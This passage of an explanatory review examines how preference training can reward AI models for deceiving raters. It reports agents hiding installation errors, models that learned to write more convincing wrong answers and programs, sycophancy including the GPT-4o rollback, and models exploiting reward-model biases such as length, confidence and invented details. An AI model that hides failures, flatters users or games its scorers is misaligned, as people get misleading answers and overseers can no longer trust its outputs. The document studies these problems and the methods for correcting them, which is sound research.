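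If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped or failed and hid the failure. If a rater thinks these are equally likely, they value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than a visible failure. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 on average, although its true value is 3.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Apparent value if the rater thinks a silent log hides a failure with 50% probability | Apparent value at 90% probability |
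|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training on the rater's choices produces an agent that hides errors if the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure below five in six, and one that shows errors if the rater puts it higher.

The rater mistakenly judges the log by old expectations. Once the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, a silent log always means failure, and a rater who knew this would value it at −5. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between true and apparent value disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, but they consider this unrealistic.

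A rater's suspicion can also lead the agent to act harmfully. If the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop, because an attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But the suspicious rater values a silent log at −4.4 because it might hide errors, so training favours attempting the installation anyway and leaving any errors visible.

Lang and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, the behaviour raters like best must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both if it differs from the behaviour that is actually best. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same log. Deceptive inflation means that the raters' favourite looks better than the best behaviour and that raters overestimate it more. Overjustification means that raters underestimate it less, but its true value is lower. The result also applies to training methods that skip the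 reward model.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the best-scoring behaviour. It doesn't predict how serious either fault will be, so researchers need to test real raters to find out.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A shortage of time can hide errors from raters, just as a camera angle can. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied its effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.) In one task, an AI model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because people without a time limit had already determined the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems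 came with an average of 34 tests each.

Asking people to score every output during training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used substitutes for human raters. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models. For the programming task, they first observed that raters wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

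Real people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each answer. The ten programmers, all students, had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | Mistaken judgements overall, before → after |
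|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, human raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points in the three set-ups, while correctness barely improved in any of them. Wen and colleagues compared only problems that the AI model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

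The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or perhaps 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could check a quotation or two but otherwise had to go by how the argument sounded. Before training, wrong answers were often easy to spot. For example, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible, so coherence became a less useful sign of a correct answer.

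Wrong programs similarly became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own few tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58 per cent but contained an easily spotted mistake. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

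Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens before it was given to the AI model. In about 87 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

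Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer AI model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. They also found that the code cut off about 30 per cent of the programming problems. It also limited program length, which may have favoured dense code that people find hard to read.

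*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They defend the blind reward models as realistic because people with limited time can't check long texts either. This is only partly convincing, since even a rater with three minutes can do some checking, which these reward models could not. The AI model itself also had little chance of learning the right answers.

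However, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the test with human raters. In the original test, arguments shaped to please a blind scorer also fooled people who had the full passage, so training can evidently find raters' weaknesses when the AI model can't get the correct answers. The original study probably overstates how much this happens when the model can earn approval by being right.

### Agreement as a route to approval

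Even with more time, raters may prefer an answer because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in Anthropic's training data. They had an AI model compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature affected which response the rater had chosen when the other features stayed the same.

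Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters chose. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. But a slight preference can have a large effect if training acts on it repeatedly, as selection did in the example of bees and deceptive flowers.

Sharma and colleagues also showed raters two replies to a person with a mistaken belief, one that agreed convincingly and one that explained the mistake. The raters were third parties and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Neither reply flattered the rater, so vanity can't explain this. Sycophantic answers may therefore succeed both because people like agreement and because they can't always tell when it is wrong.

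Preference training may not be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2, an Anthropic model, before its preference training began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes practice on example conversations as well as preference training, so raters' choices probably strengthen a tendency that can begin earlier.

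Sycophancy remains common in some kinds of conversation. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis of how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. The analysis found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. On both subjects, users may hold strong views that an AI model can't easily check.

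Researchers know less about the effect on users. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) pointed out that studies of sycophancy generally don't measure how people perceive it, and that researchers use the word for several different things. A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), did look at effects and concluded that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. If so, people's approval of an answer is a poor guide to whether it serves them well.

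### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

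OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together weakened its main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and because the update changed several things at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

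OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial relied on much the same receivers as the training. If users like agreement, a model that agrees more will do well in both, so a good result in the trial is weak evidence that the training didn't exploit that bias.

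OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, block releases over behavioural problems even when users' ratings looked good, and give more weight to expert testers. An expert checking for flattery is probably a harder receiver to please with agreement than a user who wants advice.

### Voters who reward style

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to please raters. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two AI models and votes for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the organisers controlled for the length and formatting of responses. Such a control estimates how much extra length, headings or lists raise a response's chance of winning, then removes that advantage from each model's score.

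Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much a model's ranking could depend on which version was tested. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* says this version ranked second, and users soon noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* cites a user's post that put the public version in 32nd place.

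The experimental version fell from second to fifth when the ranking controlled for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Length and formatting therefore explain part of its success, but apparently much less than the whole gap between the two versions. The rest of the gap could come from better answers or from aspects of style that the control missed. Ranks also exaggerate differences where many models have similar scores.

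Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the control to emoji and emotional tone. This may remove too much, because a warmer response may also be a better one. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges that the analysis is observational and can't rule out such links. An experiment that changed a response's tone but not its content would better separate the effects of the two.

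Controls of this kind have since spread. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard, launched in 2025, that adjusts for length, formatting and how long a response takes to load. The adjustment protects the ranking from these biases, but voters still have them, so a developer who trains directly on the raw votes will still reward style.

### Better-informed raters

OpenAI added white lines to a robot-grasping scene to help raters judge depth, which suggests that developers should give raters a better view instead of asking them to be more suspicious. The best measurements of how much this could help come from scorers that have access to the right answer.

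Wen and colleagues retrained their models on true correctness and tested the results on 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the imperfect scores. On the reading task, raters said they were unsure more often, because the training had rewarded choosing the right answer without making the arguments more persuasive.

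Sharma and colleagues compared scorers by having a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each of 266 misconceptions and letting each scorer pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 picked a reply that failed to correct the user about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25 per cent, though no real rater knows every answer. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored helped only a little.

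Another approach is to leave raters as they are and correct for what they can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their software-installation examples. Training that accounted for what the rater saw and believed produced the best behaviour in three versions, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, while ordinary training produced it in none. In the fourth version, the agent still hid its errors, because the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to show that hiding them was worse. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe, which they rarely do in any detail.

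Changing the rating form to score accuracy separately may not be enough, because this does little to help raters who can't tell whether an answer is accurate. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately significantly improved the judgements of AI evaluators, especially on accuracy, but not those of crowd workers.

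Developers also can't yet rely on an AI model's internal activity to detect deception. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on their own model's misleading programs, possibly because nothing in that model's training required it to represent its wrong programs as wrong.

AI systems might help raters by breaking a task into parts, generating tests, criticising an answer or debating both sides of a question. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, although William Saunders and colleagues had done so for AI-written criticism. An aid that helps with ordinary mistakes might help much less with those that remain after a model is trained on raters' approval. Researchers could test this by repeating the three-minute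 reading test with and without the aid, using answers from an AI model trained on the same raters' judgements.

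## AI systems that exploit the errors of reward models

A reward model scores outputs in place of human raters for most of preference training, and it learns some of its biases from them. Other biases come from accidental patterns in its training data, and raters may not share these. People can expose an accidental bias by judging the same outputs as the reward model, but they may well overlook a bias they share with it.

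### How a reward model acquires biases

During its own training, a reward model gives the two responses in each pair scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the usual formula turns the difference into a probability that the rater chose the first:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a rater will choose the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probabilities to the choices raters actually made. The data don't include the raters' reasons, so the model can learn to reward any feature that helps predict their choices. If raters choose informative answers and informative answers tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length.

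Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated copied biases from accidental ones by comparing reward models with people. They had an AI model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, three people and four reward models judged each of 100 pairs of responses. The reward models were all trained on the same public collection of preferences.

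The preference for lists looks like a copy. When only one of two responses in the training data used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did and disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of pairs. (This may not even be a fault, since lists are often easier to read.)

Raters, by contrast, had only slightly preferred jargon, choosing the response that contained it 54.4 per cent of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for each of jargon and vagueness, so tossing a coin would have matched people's judgements better. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Part of the gap may arise because the rewriting made the features unusually conspicuous to people.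 But the reward models had evidently made a slight tendency in the data much stronger.

Two years earlier, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern with response length. In *A Long Way to Go*, they trained reward models on three sets of preferences, then trained AI models to score well on those reward models.

| Source of the preferences | Longer response preferred in the data | Correlation between length and score | Share of the score gain not explained by length |
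|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| Automatically generated (RLCD) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The reward model with the strongest preference for long answers was trained on the data with the weakest, so raters' liking for long answers can't fully explain the model's preference. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models made low-confidence predictions on most training pairs. The confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. Length is easier for a network to detect than quality, so a reward model that learns little else may rely heavily on length.

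The researchers calculated the last column by comparing responses of similar length from before and after training. On the WebGPT questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and almost none of the gain in score remained after they accounted for length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the same questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a model trained with the real reward model. The judges may also have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave even longer answers, which won only 48 per cent of the time.

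*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten leading reward models scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model. One model's highest-scoring answers included "love", "felicity" and "wonder", but the rankings varied a great deal, even between models from the same developer. This suggests that reward models do not only copy their raters, because those trained on similar data should then produce similar rankings.

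The reward models also tended to overvalue common words and to give low scores to words for some groups, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suspect that the low scores are a side effect of training against harmful content. If so, the models learned an accidental correlation with serious consequences, penalizing words for these groups when raters had objected only to insults against them.

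Some of a reward model's biases may predate its training on preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in reward models' values to the language models they were built from. Correcting errors in the raters' choices might not remove these biases.

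### Choosing the best of 16 responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as *best-of-n sampling*. An invented example shows how this exploits a bias. Suppose that each response has a quality *q* and a length *l*, which are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is

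score = *q* + *b* × *l*

where *b* is the strength of its bias towards length. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + *b*²), so the winning response has on average

*q* = 1.77/√(1 + *b*²) and *l* = 1.77*b*/√(1 + *b*²)

With *b* = 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises quality by about 1.58 and length by about 0.79. If each unit of length reduces the true value to the user by *c*, the true value changes by 1.77(1 − *bc*)/√(1 + *b*²). The user is worse off when *bc* is above 1, which here means when *c* is above 2.

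The procedure only generates 16 responses, compares their scores and keeps the highest-scoring one. No step represents the reward model or its bias toward longer responses, and the AI model that writes the responses doesn't change.

The table shows what happens with more responses to choose from. All figures are average changes from a single random response.

| Number of responses | Quality | Length | True value if a unit of length costs 1 | True value if a unit costs 3 | True value if the cost is *l*² |
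|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | −0.79 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 | −1.12 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 1.45 | −1.45 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 1.72 | −1.72 | 0.66 |

When each extra unit of length lowers the true value by a fixed amount, choosing from more responses either always raises the true value or always lowers it. In the last column, small departures from the usual length hardly matter but large ones are harmful. The true value therefore peaks with around 50 responses to choose from and then declines, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. The reward model's bias stays the same, but choosing from more responses selects ones for which the bias matters more.

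Quality and length may also be correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, choosing the best of 16 raises length by 0.53 even when the reward model has no bias towards length. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a real case of this effect with the word "AI". Four reward models gave responses containing the word lower average scores in a direct test but higher scores in best-of-*n* sampling, because the AI model's responses with the word were also better written. Testing a reward model by itself can therefore miss a feature that training will strengthen.

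### How far a score can be pushed

Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised an AI model's responses against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

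The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the *KL divergence*. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as its square root, the change in gold score was close to

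best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors wear them away. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then held up in a test with 60,000.

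With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The size of the AI model under training made less difference. A larger model gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. Developers often penalise an AI model for moving away from that point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

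Gao and colleagues also considered a case like the best-of-16 example, where the score is true quality plus independent noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the gold score rises more slowly than the reward model's score but never falls. They therefore attributed most of the observed decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better across the range of lengths in that data but not beyond it.

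The gold scorer is itself a reward model, so its errors are treated as correct scores, and the experiment can't detect the exploitation of raters' mistakes. If the small reward models share some of the gold scorer's errors, the real decline in quality could also be worse than the curves suggest.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation, presumably because the AI model can pick up the same accidental patterns directly from the data.

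The role of data was less clear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further from the original model helps only as far as the data can support it. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to choosing among draws from a normal distribution on the basis of noisy comparisons, so the best-of-16 example may be less of a caricature than it looks.

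### Biases in newer reward models

Reward models' best-known bias, a preference for longer answers, has partly reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, with the right answer either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model was much more likely to pick the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to pick the right answer when it was padded. Some padded right answers scored lower than concise wrong ones. An AI model trained with a reward model that marks down longer answers might learn to leave out useful explanation.

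Reward models still favour answers that sound confident. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. The models are still sycophantic too, and favoured a user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time on questions they otherwise got right.

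Researchers had to suspect each of these biases before they could test for it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for such biases. An AI model examines scored responses and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other AI models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. The search keeps the features that raise the reward model's score but make the response worse according to an AI judge, then proposes variations on them and repeats the cycle.

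Wang and colleagues applied this to a reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. On questions about politics, it gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search began with a typing error in one sampled response, then moved to spelling mistakes, repeated words, extra spaces, and finally triple spaces. The researchers found an effective stimulus that nobody would have thought to try, much as Ponce and colleagues did with a monkey's neurons.

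For questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with specific false details, although the AI judge preferred those responses only about 16 per cent of the time. A bias can also depend on the type of question. The reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but had no detectable preference for them across a broad mix of prompts, so a test that averages over many topics could miss this bias.

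Training may never exploit some of these biases. Training can't reinforce triple spaces between words if the AI model never produces them, just as selection can't increase a scent compound that no orchid makes. AI models do invent details, so the preference for false details is probably the more dangerous of the two. The search is also incomplete, since it found candidate biases for only 7 of the 20 topics.

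Other automatic methods have found related biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six in one reward model from only 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a set of benchmark preferences instead of a reward model and recovered patterns involving length, formatting and apologetic refusals without any instruction to look for them. Developers could use a search like this to find such patterns in preference data before training a reward model on it.

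### Correcting a known bias

The obvious remedy for length bias is to balance the data so that longer responses are preferred no more often than shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the results varied widely. On the WebGPT data, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On the automatically generated data, the correlation hardly changed. Only the Stack Exchange data gave a good result: AI judges preferred answers from the model trained with the balanced data 57 per cent of the time, and those answers were much shorter. Perhaps the Stack Exchange data contained other signs of quality that the reward model could learn once length stopped being useful.

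Subtracting points for length during training worked no better. In two of the three settings the AI model failed to learn, and in the third AI judges preferred the result of ordinary training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction didn't solve over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Even when extra length doesn't raise the score, training can still exploit other errors.

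Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added *counterfactual data* to the reward model's training. They took responses that raters had rejected, rewrote them to exaggerate a feature such as jargon, and trained the model on pairs in which the exaggerated response always lost. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average, with little change in general performance. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points for lists and sycophancy, because the reward models had not originally favoured these features more than people did. The method therefore seems best suited to accidental biases, and developers should compare a reward model's preferences with people's before deciding what to correct.

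Fein and colleagues edited reward models directly. They compared each model's internal activity for padded and concise answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before the model computed its final score. They then had each model choose the best of 64 responses to new prompts. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The edit reduced biases towards length, confidence and the position of an answer, but it couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

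*BiasReducer* (2026) edits the part of the network that produces the final score, and reports average gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. These gains are large, but such tests measure how well a reward model ranks existing responses. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that making the score much less biased may improve the selected responses only slightly.

Developers can also combine several reward models in an *ensemble*, so that a response needs to score well with all or most of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later found, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), that averaging the scores of small reward models gave no significant advantage over using the latest one alone, although ensembles of larger ones did better.

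Averaging the scores of several reward models should cancel errors that differ between them, but not errors they all learned from the same data. *Alignment Tampering* describes an extreme failure of a related method, which averages the models' internal settings instead. The combined model favoured responses containing the word "AI" in 96.8 per cent of comparisons.

### Frozen and retrained scorers

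All these corrections can leave the reward model unchanged while the AI model changes. The reward model's errors then stay the same throughout training, so the AI model can keep moving towards whichever of them raise its score. As it does, its outputs become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable.

Developers can instead retrain the reward model as the AI model changes. After a period of training, they collect judgements of the AI model's current outputs, train a new reward model on data that includes those judgements, and resume training the AI model. If the AI model has started to pad its answers, raters now see the padded answers and can reject them. The new reward model can learn from those rejections, so padding may no longer earn a higher reward.

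Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model. If training covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score should be higher than with one round by β*d* log *k*. The second round adds 0.69β*d*, while the fourth adds only 0.29β*d*. Retraining leaves α unchanged, so on this account it doesn't recover the gain lost to ordinary noise in the scores.

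Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of retraining, using a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer in place of raters. Each round added judgements of responses to 1,000 instructions. With one round, the gold score eventually fell below its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed above, even when the AI model had moved equally far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which fits the predicted slowdown. A little over-optimisation remained in every setup they tried.

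Two choices made a large difference. Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, perhaps because a reward model trained without examples of the old faults can start to reward them again. Restarting the AI model from its original state in each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round. Models that had badly over-optimised in an early round often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, partly because their outputs had become too uniform for further training to improve them.

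Wolf and colleagues used small models, including one with only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones. Their gold scorer also labelled every new response correctly by definition. Human raters would reject triple spaces, but they might approve a well-written false detail in every round. Retraining can therefore remove a reward model's accidental biases, but each new set of human judgements would bring back the biases it learned from raters.

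## Whether exploiting a bias is deception, and what changes when the exploiter knows the receiver

An AI model that put triple spaces between words to get a higher score from a reward model would be exploiting a bias, but it wouldn't obviously be deceiving anyone. Deception requires the receiver to get something wrong, whereas any response is enough for exploitation. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether the sender must intend the mistake.

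### Definitions by effect

Biologists usually define deception by its effects, because most animals probably lack the intention to deceive. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, compare the main definitions of this type. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's 2005 definition requires that the receiver respond as if what the signal usually indicates were true when it isn't, and that the sender benefit from the response. The receiver doesn't have to lose anything.

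Brian Skyrms's 2010 definition requires the sender to gain and the receiver to lose, systematically, compared with the receiver's best response to the real situation. The signal must also misinform. Skyrms measures the information a signal gives about a state of the world as

log₂(*P*(state | signal)/*P*(state))

where the top probability takes the signal into account and the bottom one doesn't. A signal misinforms if it makes the actual state less probable or some other state more probable.

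In Lloyd's counts, *Photinus* males produced 7,988 flash patterns and drew 13 answers, only two of them from females of their own species. The chance that a pattern had reached such a female was about 0.025 per cent before an answer and 15 per cent after one, a gain of about 9.3 bits. An answer from a *Photuris* female therefore misinformed the male. But a *Photinus* female's answer misinformed him too, because it raised the probability of a predator by the same factor. Skyrms's definition doesn't count her as a deceiver, because approaching her is the male's best response. This example suggests why some critics think the focus on misinformation makes Skyrms's account too liberal.

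Artiga and Paternotte drop the requirements of gain and loss. On their account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform a receiver or withhold information from it, and it succeeds. A trait's function is the effect that explains why it exists, whether selection favoured that effect or someone intended it. This separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms its group, but such calls exist because they have often warned of real predators.

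Artiga and Paternotte's main argument against requiring deception to benefit the deceiver is that people tell white lies, some of which help the listener at the liar's expense. They found no real biological case of deception that benefits both sides, so they imagined one. The fiddler crab's mud pillar, which probably benefits both sexes, may be a real example. Skyrms's definition excludes the pillar because the female loses nothing. Artiga and Paternotte's definition includes it if males build pillars because females mistake them for something else. One could reply that the female was looking for cover and found it, so the pillar didn't misinform her.

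### Definitions by intention

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Francis Ward and colleagues adapted this definition to AI in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), defining belief and intention by what an agent does. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and applies them to a simple game.

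In the game, a defender is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is standing firm if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Suppose the attacker attacks when the defender retreats but not when it stands firm. A weak defender then gets 2 points for standing firm and 1 for retreating, so it stands firm.

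An agent *believes* a statement, in this sense, if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. The attacker holds back as it would from a strong defender, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. An agent *intends* an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, meaning that it would have been willing to choose differently had the outcome been guaranteed. If the weak defender were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would retreat and get 3 points, so it stands firm to prevent the attack. It doesn't share the attacker's false belief, because it doesn't itself act as though it were strong, and it therefore deceives the attacker.

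This definition requires less than the traditional one. The defender must intend the attacker's decision, but it need not intend the false belief or even know that the attacker has beliefs. A sender could therefore meet the definition while knowing very little about the receiver.

### An orchid, a firefly and a sycophantic model

A bee orchid deceives under all the functional definitions. The male bee responds as he would to a female, the orchid gains a pollinator, and the bee loses at least some time. The orchid doesn't meet the intentional definition, because it would give off the same scent even if its pollination were guaranteed. Selection might well reduce a useless scent over many generations, so the population does adjust in roughly the way the definition requires. But the population doesn't produce the signal, and calling its adjustment an intention stretches the meaning of the word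 considerably.

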